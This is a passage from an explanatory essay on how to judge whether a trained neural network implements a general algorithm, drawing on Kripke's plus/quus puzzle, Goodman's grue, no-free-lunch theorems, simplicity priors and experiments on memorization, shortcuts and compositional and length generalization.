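| Look up 3,830 stored pairs and answer 0 for the rest | 3,909 |

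The second, third and fourth procedures each have one faulty step. Depending on the step, the fault makes less than 1% of the answers wrong, about half of them or all of them. The procedure that adds 1 at the end never gives a right answer, yet it is much closer to addition than the partial table is. The fifth procedure is a perfect algorithm for subtraction, and it agrees with addition only when b is 0.

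Coverage alone can't explain why the procedure that adds 1 looks like an algorithm and the partial table doesn't, even if an algorithm is always an algorithm for some target function. Subtraction has full coverage when the target function is subtraction, and the faulty procedures have full coverage of the functions they actually compute. So does the partial table, which computes the function that gives the right sum for 3,830 pairs and 0 for the others. If the evaluator may choose the target function after seeing the procedure, every procedure has full coverage.

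Some formal definitions of an algorithm do not refer to right answers. *Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) defines an algorithm as a finite graph in which arrows labeled with operations lead from a starting state to a final state. A program implements the algorithm if it can be built by replacing each arrow with a smaller program that carries out the labeled operation. A program with a faulty step may fail to implement the intended algorithm, but it can still implement another one. Markov's definition is stricter because it requires an algorithm to reach the desired result.

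### A description much shorter than the table

A complete table also satisfies Seiller's definition, with a separate arrow for each entry. Seiller therefore adds that an algorithm should be a succinct description of the program that implements it. This requirement could serve as the inner mark that Block was unable to supply. Dowe and Hájek made a related proposal about the Turing Test in the 1990s. McDermott reports that they required a program to be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world.

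To make this precise, Seiller chooses a function f that grows more slowly than program size, so that f(n)/n approaches 0 as n increases. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

With f(n) = √n, for example, a program of a million bits would need an algorithm of at most 1,000 bits. If a fixed method turns each description into one program, nearly all million-bit programs would fail this standard, because there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. Seiller infers that neural networks with generic parameters should not be expected to have succinct algorithms. Training does not pick parameters at random, though, so this is weak evidence about any particular trained network.

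Requiring a short description handles the faulty procedures well, since each takes only a line or two to describe, whatever its coverage. The partial table takes much more because the description has to specify which 3,830 pairs it contains, which requires roughly 11,000 bits for a random selection. But shortness alone is a weak requirement. A program that always answers 0 is even shorter than the adding procedure, and it counts as an algorithm only for a trivial function.

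The complete table is harder to deal with. A program of a few lines can print all 12,769 sums in order, so the table's contents also have a very short description. The requirement therefore has to be a short description of the steps that the system itself carries out. But a lookup also takes one short step if "find the entry for a and b" counts as a basic operation. Under Seiller's definition of implementation, any program implements a graph with a single arrow, whose label stands for the whole program. The fixed method of turning descriptions into programs prevents this trick, but someone has to choose the method, and that choice determines which operations a description may take for granted.

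Length is also of little use when the domain is very small. A table with the entries 4, 6, 8 and 10 is about as short as the formula that generates them.

### Speed of relearning

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that learns to turn the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 into the outputs 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two (2x + 2), add one and then double the result (2(x + 1)), or recall four memorized answers. If these four inputs are the whole domain, no untrained input is left to test. Adding inputs could expose memorization but could never distinguish the two formulas, because they agree for every x.

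The usual way to tell such algorithms apart is to look for parts of the network that correspond to their steps, such as a part that represents x + 1. Morrison thinks that this approach has explained only a handful of networks, perhaps because most networks have no such parts. He proposes to define the algorithm by how quickly the network learns other tasks. If a network uses 2x + 2, learning 4x + 2 requires one adjustment, from doubling to multiplying by four. Learning 4x + 4 requires two, because the number added also has to change. A network that uses 2(x + 1) needs only one adjustment to learn 4x + 4, which equals 4(x + 1), but two to learn 4x + 2, which equals 4(x + 1/2). A network that has memorized its answers has to change all four in either case, so it should learn both tasks equally quickly.

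The same idea could apply to a network trained on every pair modulo 113, which someone could retrain to give a + b + 1 instead of a + b. If the network combines rotations, one more rotation would correct every answer, whereas a table would need all 12,769 entries changed. Relearning speed might then help show which method the network uses, which the coverage criterion cannot do in this case.

Morrison tried the method on two small networks with the same design but different starting weights. Each had one input, three intermediate layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output. He trained both on 2x + 2 until their error was low, and then retrained them on three formulas of the form ax + 2 (4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2) and three of the form a(x + 1) (4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12). The first network learned the a(x + 1) formulas faster, and the second learned the ax + 2 formulas faster.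 By his definition, the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and the reverse is true of the second.

Two networks differed in this way even though they were trained on the same function, and their scores on that function could not have revealed the difference. But the evidence is thin. There were only two networks, and neither was known to have memorized its answers, so the demonstration did not test the method's prediction about memorization.

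The second network's result may also have a simpler explanation. On the inputs 1 to 4, the outputs of 4x + 2 are closer to the original outputs than those of 4x + 4 are, with an average squared difference of 30 compared with 54. A network might learn 4x + 2 faster just because its outputs have to change less. That would not explain the first network's result, because it learned the formulas whose outputs were further from the original ones faster.

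On Morrison's definition, which algorithm a network implements depends on its learning rule and its training data. He admits that this is surprising but argues that it is less objectionable than it first appears. It is still a strange result for anyone who thinks the inner process determines the algorithm. Two networks with identical weights carry out identical steps on every input, yet they could implement different algorithms if their owners planned to retrain them by different methods. If an owner fixed the weights permanently, the network would keep giving the same answers by the same steps but would no longer have a relearning speed to measure.

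## The view that the evaluator's choice of inputs decides

Under Morrison's definition, an owner's plans for retraining can affect which algorithm a network implements. On a third view of the coverage criterion, the evaluator has a similar influence. An evaluator must choose a target function, a domain and a test distribution before scoring a procedure, and different choices can turn a perfect score into a complete failure without any change to the procedure. If that is right, the claim that a network has a general algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies those choices.

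### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that examples do not determine a rule comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

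x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

She cannot refute him with her past sums, because the two functions agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the skeptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and does not dispute the speaker's memory or arithmetic, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. In a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke traces the difficulty to having given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function.

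Suppose a network is trained only on sums of numbers below 57, and it returns 125 for (68, 57). The evaluator marks this answer right if the target function is addition and wrong if it is quaddition, but the training examples fit both functions equally well. A held-out test cannot determine which function is the target, because someone has to choose the target before marking the test.

The evaluator might reply that she can simply write the rule down. Kripke considers such an instruction: to add x and y, count out x marbles into one heap and y into another, then count the two heaps together. The skeptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", a deviant interpretation of "count". The same doubt applies to any further instruction. But the view that the evaluator's choices decide does not need this much skepticism. An evaluator can be sure what addition is and still have to admit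 that her choice, not the training data, made it the target.

### What the system would answer

A natural reply is that a system's rule depends on the answers it would give, including to questions nobody has asked. Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, and perhaps a person means addition because she would answer 125 to 68 + 57. The coverage criterion also depends on what a system would answer.

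Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them. The skeptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and then every answer she would ever give fits both functions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover endless cases. For example, a glass would break if something struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though the glass would decay long before it got there.

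Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without its nature changing, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such enormous numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) adds that with such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, though nobody would credit her with that potential now.

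This objection does not apply to a network that adds modulo 113. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs and gives a definite response to each, so there are no further inputs on which its rule could turn out to be different. The objection matters more for a system that accepts inputs of any length.

Kripke's point about systematic errors applies even to small networks. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. Most people would say she is trying to add and getting it wrong. But if her dispositions determine which function she means, she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. Jared Warren has proposed counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when the person is clearheaded. One difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a description of normal situations would have to exclude infinitely many other functions,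 apparently without assuming that she means addition.

A network with a faulty step makes its mistakes on normal inputs. The adder that fails to subtract when the total is exactly 113 is either a slightly defective algorithm for addition or a flawless algorithm for another function, and its outputs cannot show which.

Kripke's main objection is that dispositions describe what a person will answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" determines what she ought to answer. He also rejects the suggestion that a machine could embody the right function. A machine can malfunction, and whether a particular output is a malfunction depends on what its designer intended.

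For coverage, this is the strongest part of the argument. A full record of a network's responses determines its coverage set for any proposed target function, but not which function is the target. A designer, a user or an evaluator has to choose it. This is much less alarming for networks than for people. Kripke's skeptic threatens the idea that anyone means anything by a word, but it is hardly surprising that a network's task comes from the people who build or test it.

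### Grue

Nelson Goodman had already raised a similar puzzle about predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But emeralds first examined after that date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

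Grue looks like a contrived combination to a speaker who starts from green and blue. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that a speaker can instead start from grue and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colors. Green is then the contrived property, because a thing is green if it is grue and someone has examined it, or bleen and nobody has. Addition has the same problem. Suppose a companion function to quus returns 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Addition then matches quus for pairs below 57 and the companion function for the rest, so it has an exception for someone who starts from these two functions.

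*Counterfactuals and Grue* offers a possible way to break the tie. The definitions are symmetrical, but claims about what would have happened may not be. Most people believe that a green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, and so would not have been grue. Someone who insists that it would still have been grue must hold that it would have been blue, so they disagree with most people about the emerald's color and not just about words.

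A similar check excludes some odd target functions, such as the one the table with blanks computes. If (100, 50) is not stored, this function gives 0 for it, but it would have given 37 if the random split had put that pair in the training set. The sum does not depend on the split, so an evaluator has a principled reason to reject any target function that changes with the training record. But quus passes the check, since its limit of 57 need not have anything to do with training.

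### No free lunch

A theorem by David Wolpert gives a mathematical version of the problem. It concerns off-training-set error, the share of wrong answers on inputs outside the training set. If every possible target function has equal weight, all learning methods have the same average off-training-set error. The theorem is called "no free lunch" because a method that does better than chance on some target functions must do worse than chance on others. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he leaves out the training inputs because a method's ability to reproduce them is usually of little interest and might give misleading results.

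A domain of five inputs, each with a yes or no answer, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the training set contains inputs 1, 2 and 3, with the answers yes, no and yes. There are four ways to complete the target function on inputs 4 and 5. The table shows how many of these two new inputs each of three procedures gets right. All three reproduce the training answers. The first continues the alternating pattern, answering no to input 4 and yes to input 5. The second does the reverse, and the third answers no to both.

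| Right answers for inputs 4 and 5 | Alternating (no, yes) | Reverse (yes, no) | Always no (no, no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each procedure has full coverage under exactly one completion, and each averages one right answer out of two on the new inputs. Counting the training inputs would obscure this, because the three procedures would then average four right answers out of five, while a procedure that ignored its training and always answered no would average only two, despite doing equally well on the new inputs.

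*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by counting. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m trained inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit the training data. For any untrained input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output. In the example, four functions fit and two of them give yes for input 4. For addition modulo 113, each of the 113 possible answers for a held-out pair is equally common among the functions that fit. Averaged over all of those functions, the score on the held-out pairs would be 1 in 113 for both the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained and the table with blanks.

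According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the fact that earlier tasks had simple rules doesn't show that the next one probably will either, because predicting the next task's function from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies. They illustrate this with imaginary creatures that each compute a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. On each of three days, a test kills every creature that gives the wrong answer. If the original population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day.

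All of this depends on giving every function equal weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that this weighting leaves a learner no structure to exploit and makes general learning futile, which contradicts experience. As an alternative, they quote Mitchell's assumption that a hypothesis that fits enough training examples will also do well on unobserved ones, and they relate it to David Hume's principle that nature is uniform. People who train a network hope for something close to this, but it is an assumption about the world that training data cannot prove.

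The theorem also does not affect the results of an actual test. Once an evaluator has chosen addition as the target and checked all 8,939 held-out pairs, no untested pairs remain. When a domain is too large to check in full, Shieber's argument from random tests still works, because it requires a random sample but no assumption about the target function.

The evaluator must not use the test to select the procedure. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that someone who generates random functions until one passes a test will get a function that still performs at chance on every other new input. Even a random test that wasn't used for selection supports conclusions only about the domain and distribution the evaluator samples from.

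### An adder that misses long carries

The choice of domain can affect the verdict even when everyone agrees on the target function. Markov wanted an algorithm's limits stated in advance, but a trained network comes without stated limits. If the domain contains only numbers below 57, addition and quaddition are the same function, so any procedure that covers one also covers the other.

An adder takes two ten-digit numbers, with zeros in front of any shorter number. For each digit of the answer, it needs to know whether a 1 carries over from the places to the right. A correct adder checks all of those places, but this one checks only the nearest three and assumes that nothing carries into them from further right.

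For numbers of up to three digits, three places are always enough, so the adder gets all 1,000,000 pairs right. With longer numbers, it misses a carry that travels too far. This happens when the two digits in some place add up to 10 or more, which starts a carry, and the digits in each of the next three places to the left add up to exactly 9, which passes the carry along.

Suppose that an evaluator draws every digit at random from 0 to 9. The chance that two digits add up to 10 or more is 0.45, and the chance that they add up to 9 is 0.1, or 0.001 for three places in a row. The carry can start in any of the seven rightmost places, since a carry that starts further left reaches the end of the number before the adder can miss it. The error rate is therefore about

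7 × 0.45 × 0.001 = 0.00315,

which gives a score of about 99.7%. But for 9,999,999,999 + 1, the adder returns 9,999,990,000 instead of 10,000,000,000.

| Test inputs | Coverage score |
|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers with up to three digits | 100% |
| Ten-digit pairs with random digits | About 99.7% |
| Pairs that add up to exactly 10,000,000,000 | About 0.00001% |
| A number that ends in at least four 9s, plus 1 | 0% |

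An evaluator who tries 100 random ten-digit pairs has about a 73% chance of seeing no mistakes. Someone who uses the adder to check whether pairs of amounts make up ten billion will see mistakes almost every time. An evaluator could produce any score between 0 and 100% by mixing easy and hard pairs. If the adder looked at four places instead of three, its error rate on random pairs would fall to about 0.03%, but it would still get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong.

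This is a good argument against treating any one score as the adder's true degree of generality, but a weaker argument that there is no fact of the matter. If the domain is all ten-digit pairs, about 3 × 10^17 of the 10^20 pairs lie outside the adder's coverage set, whichever pairs the evaluator tries. The adder therefore lacks full coverage of that domain, and a high score on random pairs only makes this harder to notice. If the domain stops at three digits, the adder does have full coverage. Setting aside which inputs an evaluator ought to try, the test distribution has less influence than the target function and the domain, because it can hide a failure but cannot make incomplete coverage complete.

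### A preference for simple rules

If the examples leave many rules open, a preference for simple ones might settle which of them to expect. The philosopher David Lewis thought that something like this answers Kripke's skeptic. In his view, adding large numbers is going on as before, whereas quadding them is "worse by a disjunction", so addition is a more natural thing to mean. Boghossian could see no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke objected to appeals to simplicity, arguing that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses about themselves. His objection seems fair for people, but it doesn't help the skeptic with networks, because an evaluator has to compare hypotheses about a network anyway.

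The more serious difficulty is to say what makes a rule simple. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers from 0 to 18 and arithmetic modulo 19. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples. The obvious one is f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, because the added product is 0 for each of the three examples, and it sends 0 to 9.

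Statisticians often recommend choosing from a small family of functions to reduce the risk of a coincidental fit. This does not decide between f₁ and f₂, because f₁ belongs to the family ax + b and f₂ to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and each family has 361 members. Preferring formulas with low powers of x is not enough either, since it works badly for a function as plain as rounding down to a multiple of ten. Preferring short descriptions raises the problem of grue and bleen again, because the length of a description depends on its language, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language.

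They propose favoring rules that are accessible to a learner, given what the learner already knows or can look up. They call this background the learner's information vantage point. From an ordinary vantage point, a learner can settle on f₁ after the first example but cannot pick out f₂ until all three have arrived, because the formula for f₂ has the examples built into it.

The formal version uses Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. If the shortest program for quaddition is 20 bits longer than the shortest one for addition, addition starts out favored by about a million to one. Sums of numbers below 57 leave these odds unchanged because both programs predict them equally well, so the learner still predicts 125 for 68 + 57.

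Ebtekar and colleagues give the programs access to the learner's background information and prove a limit on how far any rival can outperform the result. They measure performance by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the actual outcome falls. Up to a constant, a rival's advantage cannot exceed the information about the data that its code already contains and the learner's background lacks.

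This is probably the best available reason to expect addition to continue in the usual way, but it does not completely remove the evaluator's choice. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and the paper guarantees only that no realistic method would do much better, not that the predictions will be right. The ranking of rules also depends on a vantage point, and an AI system's engineers determine what information it starts with. People who share most of their background will usually agree on which rule is more accessible, so in practice the choice is much less free than the example of grue suggests.

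### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Even when everyone agrees on how to measure simplicity, the simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that has to recognize strings of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four symbols, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A lookup table that accepts only these two strings fits the training set perfectly and can be shorter than a rule that compares the lengths of the two blocks. A learner that always chooses the shortest fitting rule may therefore choose the table, and will then reject 000111.

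Here too, the score depends on the test distribution. Only one of the 1,024 strings of ten symbols qualifies, so the lookup table classifies 99.9% of those strings correctly. But it scores 0% on qualifying strings longer than four symbols.

Simplicity does provide a guarantee when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Yang and colleagues restate a standard result for a rule that takes L bits to describe and fits n randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further random examples is at most

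(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If a 1,000-bit rule fits 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on its error rate is about 0.7%. The bound does not apply to inputs from a different distribution than the examples.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They trained two kinds of transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 10. One reads the entire written record of the calculation at every step. The other, a recursive model, works on each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer. In six experiments, they planted a signal in the record that matched the answer throughout training but no longer matched it in the test. The recursive model had no access to the signal.

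On new problems in which the signal still matched, the full-record models scored at least 99.7%. When the signal no longer matched, they scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, while the recursive models scored between 86.0% and 99.7%. In one experiment, the signal was a value from an earlier step that the model could copy. The full-record model answered 7.0% of the altered problems correctly and copied the planted value in 92.7%.

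In the training data, evaluating the expression and copying the planted value gave the same answers, just as plus and quus do for numbers below 57. The model went on to copy, and if copying were the target function, its coverage score on the altered problems would be 92.7% and the experiment would look like a success. The model seems to have learned a fairly general rule that its trainers did not want.

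Yang and colleagues also prove that this kind of failure can affect subproblems from training. If a full-record learner finds a shorter rule than any that uses only the current subproblem, there must be at least one training subproblem that it answers correctly within the full record but differently when the subproblem appears alone. A preference for short rules can therefore determine how a learner handles untrained inputs, but the result depends on what the learner can read and may not be what an evaluator has in mind.

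### Agreement between networks

Another way to reply is to look for evidence of a general rule without choosing a target function. If only the training examples guided a network, networks with different starting weights should extend those examples to new inputs in different ways. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 20 networks on 50,000 images with the true labels, and another 20 on the same images with random labels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

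Each network gives a probability for each of the ten classes. To measure disagreement, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p₁, …, p_M are the predictions of M networks for an image, p̄ is their average and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

D = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m).

Suppose one network is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a ship. Their average prediction is half cat and half ship, which has an entropy of one bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so D is one bit. If both networks instead give cat and ship equal probability, D is zero because their predictions are the same.

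The networks trained on true labels disagreed little on both training and unseen images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Their accuracy on unseen images stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. When random pixels replaced the photographs, the networks disagreed on unseen inputs about as much as if each had picked a class at random. The networks trained on random labels disagreed slightly less, so they may have shared some weak tendency.

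Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias, or built-in preference among rules, when they memorize arbitrary labels. Many functions fit the same 50,000 labeled photographs and differ on every other input, yet 20 networks trained on the true labels gave much the same answers on new inputs. The examples, the network design and the training method must together have favored some of these functions over others. Earlier work they cite also found that disagreement between independently trained networks closely tracks their error on new inputs.

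However, agreement does not show that the shared answers are right. Twenty copies of the table with blanks would agree on every held-out pair and nearly always be wrong. If two networks each copied the planted value in 92.7% of the altered problems, they would agree on at least 85.4% of them. The limited-carry adder agrees with a correct adder on 99.7% of random ten-digit pairs. Networks can agree because they have found the intended rule, or because they share a shortcut or a default answer.

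Disagreement between networks may be more informative. Each of the 20 networks trained on random labels computes some function, and has full coverage if that function is the target. But no one could have named the function in advance, and the next network computes a different one. This is fairly good evidence that the labels the networks give to unseen images do not come from a rule in the training examples. It also weakens the idea that any target function is as good as any other, because some targets predict what a newly trained network will do, while others only describe one network after the fact.

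Kripke's solution to his puzzle also relies on agreement. On his reading of Wittgenstein, members of a community can say that someone means addition if they observe that her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and no deeper fact about her is necessary. Twenty networks with one design and one training set are a poor substitute for such a community, since they are likely to share the same mistakes. Agreement among networks with different designs and training examples would be better evidence of a common rule, but an evaluator would still have to decide whether that rule was the intended one.

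## Which untrained inputs should count

An evaluator with a target function still has to choose which untrained inputs to test. For addition modulo 113 the choice hardly matters, because a computer can test all 8,939 held-out pairs. Most tasks have far too many inputs for that, and a procedure can do well on one kind of untrained input and badly on another. Researchers have used at least five rules to choose inputs. The table applies each rule to a system that has learned to add from random pairs of ten-digit numbers.

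| Inputs that count | Example |
|---|---|
| New draws from the training distribution | Another random pair of ten-digit numbers |
| Inputs out of reach of familiar fragments | A pair that swapping interchangeable parts cannot turn into a training pair |
| All legal inputs, including longer ones | A pair of fifty-digit numbers |
| Familiar tasks under changed rules | A pair of numbers to add in base nine |
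| Unusual but legal states | 9,999,999,999 + 1 |

### New draws from the training distribution

The ordinary held-out test uses new draws from the training distribution. A table of training examples can answer these correctly only by luck, and by Shieber's argument a high score on a random sample is strong evidence of how a procedure would do on the rest of the distribution. But a new draw may closely resemble a training example, and a procedure can then answer it with little more than stored examples.

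Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, asked how well a system could perform by storage alone. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, given an image of 28 × 28 black or white pixels. A single table with a row for every possible image would need 2^784 rows, and 60,000 training images would leave nearly all of them blank. Chatterjee instead built a network of small tables, with five layers of 1,024 tables each and a final table for the answer. Each table reads eight bits, so it has 256 rows. During training, it counts how often each pattern of eight bits comes with each of the two answers, and afterward it outputs the more common answer for the pattern it reads. The first layer reads randomly chosen pixels, and each later layer reads outputs from the layer before.

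This network got 89% of the training images right and 87% of 10,000 held-out images, where guessing would get 50%. With 12 bits per table, the figures were 99% and 90%. With 16 bits, the network was almost perfect on the training images, but its held-out accuracy fell to 66%. A still simpler method, which stores every training image and gives a new image the answer of the nearest stored one, scored 97% on the held-out images in the same comparison. Logistic regression, which learns one weighted sum of the pixels, scored 87%, so the held-out test would rank it well below a store of examples.

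Experiments on associative memories help explain when stored examples are enough. An associative memory stores pairs of cues and targets, and a new cue moves it toward the best-fitting pair. In *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) tested one on artificial cues from eight regions but stored examples from only six. Accuracy on new cues from those six regions rose from about 21% to 39% as the stored cues became denser, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy on cues from the other two regions stayed at chance however much data the network stored.

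The network's accuracy on new cues also depended on how the cues were encoded. In one test, the cues were short requests to a computer assistant, and the targets were 150 intents. The network gave the right intent for 58% of new requests, where guessing would give 0.7%. Agliari and colleagues then encoded the requests so that similar sentences had unrelated codes. Accuracy on new requests dropped to 0.8%, although the network still recalled the intent for 35% of the stored ones. Its earlier success on new requests had depended on their resemblance to stored ones.

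Addition modulo 113 is less prone to this problem, because changing either number by one always changes the sum. For photographs and sentences, where similar inputs usually have the same right answer, a high held-out score is weaker evidence of a general algorithm.

### Inputs out of reach of familiar fragments

A stricter evaluator could exclude new inputs that differ from training inputs only in ways that the training data show do not affect the answer. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea for inputs of a fixed length.

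Let D be the set of training inputs and f the target function. A fragment is the contents of some, but not all, of an input's positions, and its context is the contents of the remaining positions. Two fragments at the same positions are *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in D and f gives the same output for both in every shared context. Two inputs are linked if they differ only by swapping one fragment for a k-equivalent one. The *k-coverage* of D is the set of all inputs that a chain of these links connects to a training input.

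The k-coverage is different from the "coverage" in the coverage criterion. It depends only on the training data and the target function, not on any procedure's answers, so it is the same for every network trained on that data.

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the training set contains only these three sums:

1 + 4 + 10 = 15
2 + 3 + 10 = 15
1 + 4 + 20 = 25

The fragments (1, 4) and (2, 3) share one context, a third number of 10, and give the same output there, so they are 1-equivalent. Exchanging them turns the training input (1, 4, 20) into (2, 3, 20), so this untrained input is in the 1-coverage. It is not in the 2-coverage, because the fragments would need a second shared context, such as a third number of 30. The input (0, 5, 20) is in neither coverage, because no training example contains the fragment (0, 5). A learner that can add will answer 25, but one that only exchanges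 fragments has no basis for an answer.

Chang and colleagues tested how well this boundary predicts what networks learn. In their main task, a network receives three symbols from a set of 50. The right answer comes from looking up the first two symbols in one random table, then looking up the result and the third symbol in another. They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 design on 10,000 examples. For each test input, they found the largest k whose k-coverage included it, and accuracy rose steeply with k. A single shared context was seldom enough. With 5,000 examples, the 1-coverage included every test input that combined familiar table entries, but a network needed about 20,000 examples to get all such inputs right.

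For n symbols, a learner that relies on exchanges provably needs on the order of n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26. The measured exponent hardly changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not make up for missing data.

Outside the k-coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, which is chance for 50 symbols. No learner could work out the right answers for those inputs, because they depend on an entry of a random table that never came up in training. If an evaluator counted these inputs, every possible learner would fail.

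For addition modulo 113, the rule has the opposite effect. Two different first numbers never give the same sum with the same second number, so no fragments are interchangeable and the k-coverage contains only the 3,830 training pairs. All the held-out pairs therefore count, and the network that Nanda and colleagues trained passes. But a table of the training pairs that also checks the reversed pair gets about 30% of the held-out pairs right. Chang and colleagues treat using properties of a function, such as commutativity, as a separate mechanism from pattern matching, so their boundary does not exclude pairs that can be answered this way.

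### New sequences that compute old functions

The same question arises when the new input is a sequence of instructions. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply several operations to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. They then tested the transformers on sequences of operations, using only sequences that were absent from training.

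Some of these sequences compute the same function as a sequence the network was trained on. Keeping the vowels of "orange" gives "oae", and sorting them gives "aeo". Sorting first gives "aegnor", and keeping the vowels then gives "aeo" again. The two orders give the same result for every string, so a network that has learned one as a single function can answer the other without having learned what either operation does. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences *composition equivalent*.

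For models trained only on final outputs, these equivalences explained most of the success. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 70% when all did. In another experiment, the operations were six random one-to-one tables, and no two sequences were equivalent. Models trained only on final outputs scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six operations, while models also trained on the intermediate results scored close to 100%.

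The right answers here often follow from the training data, unlike the unseen entries in Chang and colleagues' random tables. Suppose training includes A then B, C then B, and C then D. Applying A then B, undoing C then B, and applying C then D gives the result of A then D. The models trained on final outputs still failed in such cases, which is good evidence that they had not learned the separate operations.

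The result depends heavily on how strictly the evaluator defines equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of random strings. When they required a 95% match, accuracy on sequences with no recognized equivalent in training rose from 4% to 84%, because many partial equivalents now counted as new. An evaluator who used only the 95% threshold would have reported impressive generalization.

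*Module coverage* compares training with the test by how often each operation appears in each position and beside each of the other operations. In experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the two distributions moved apart, even for models trained on intermediate results. A model may therefore apply an operation correctly in the places where it appeared in training and fail to apply it elsewhere.

The effect of equivalence also appeared in a larger model, Llama3-8B, which Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the outputs of computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that compute the same function, and only slightly when it did not.

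The evaluator loses little by excluding equivalent sequences, since a system that can sort and filter in any order should also pass the test on the remaining sequences. But identifying equivalent sequences can be hard. For the string operations, it required comparing the outputs of every pair of sequences on 1,000 strings.

### Longer inputs

Euclid's method works for numbers of any length, and many people would expect the same of a general algorithm for addition. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) defines *length generalization* as the ability to handle inputs of any length after training on examples of limited length. Testing for it can expose procedures that work only within a certain range, like the adder that misses long carries.

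In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task they tried 27 designs, combining three model sizes with nine ways of representing positions, and trained each design five times. They counted a task as solved if a single trained model scored above 90% at every size, on a scale where chance is 0%.

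Some models passed at deciding whether most of the bits in a string are 1s, but none passed at binary addition or at parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd). On parity, the networks could not reliably fit even their training examples, so that failure was not really about length. On a task that involves matching brackets nested to any depth, one of the 135 trained models succeeded at every size up to 256. This shows that the design can learn a solution that extends to larger inputs, but it is not evidence that the other 134 models learned one.

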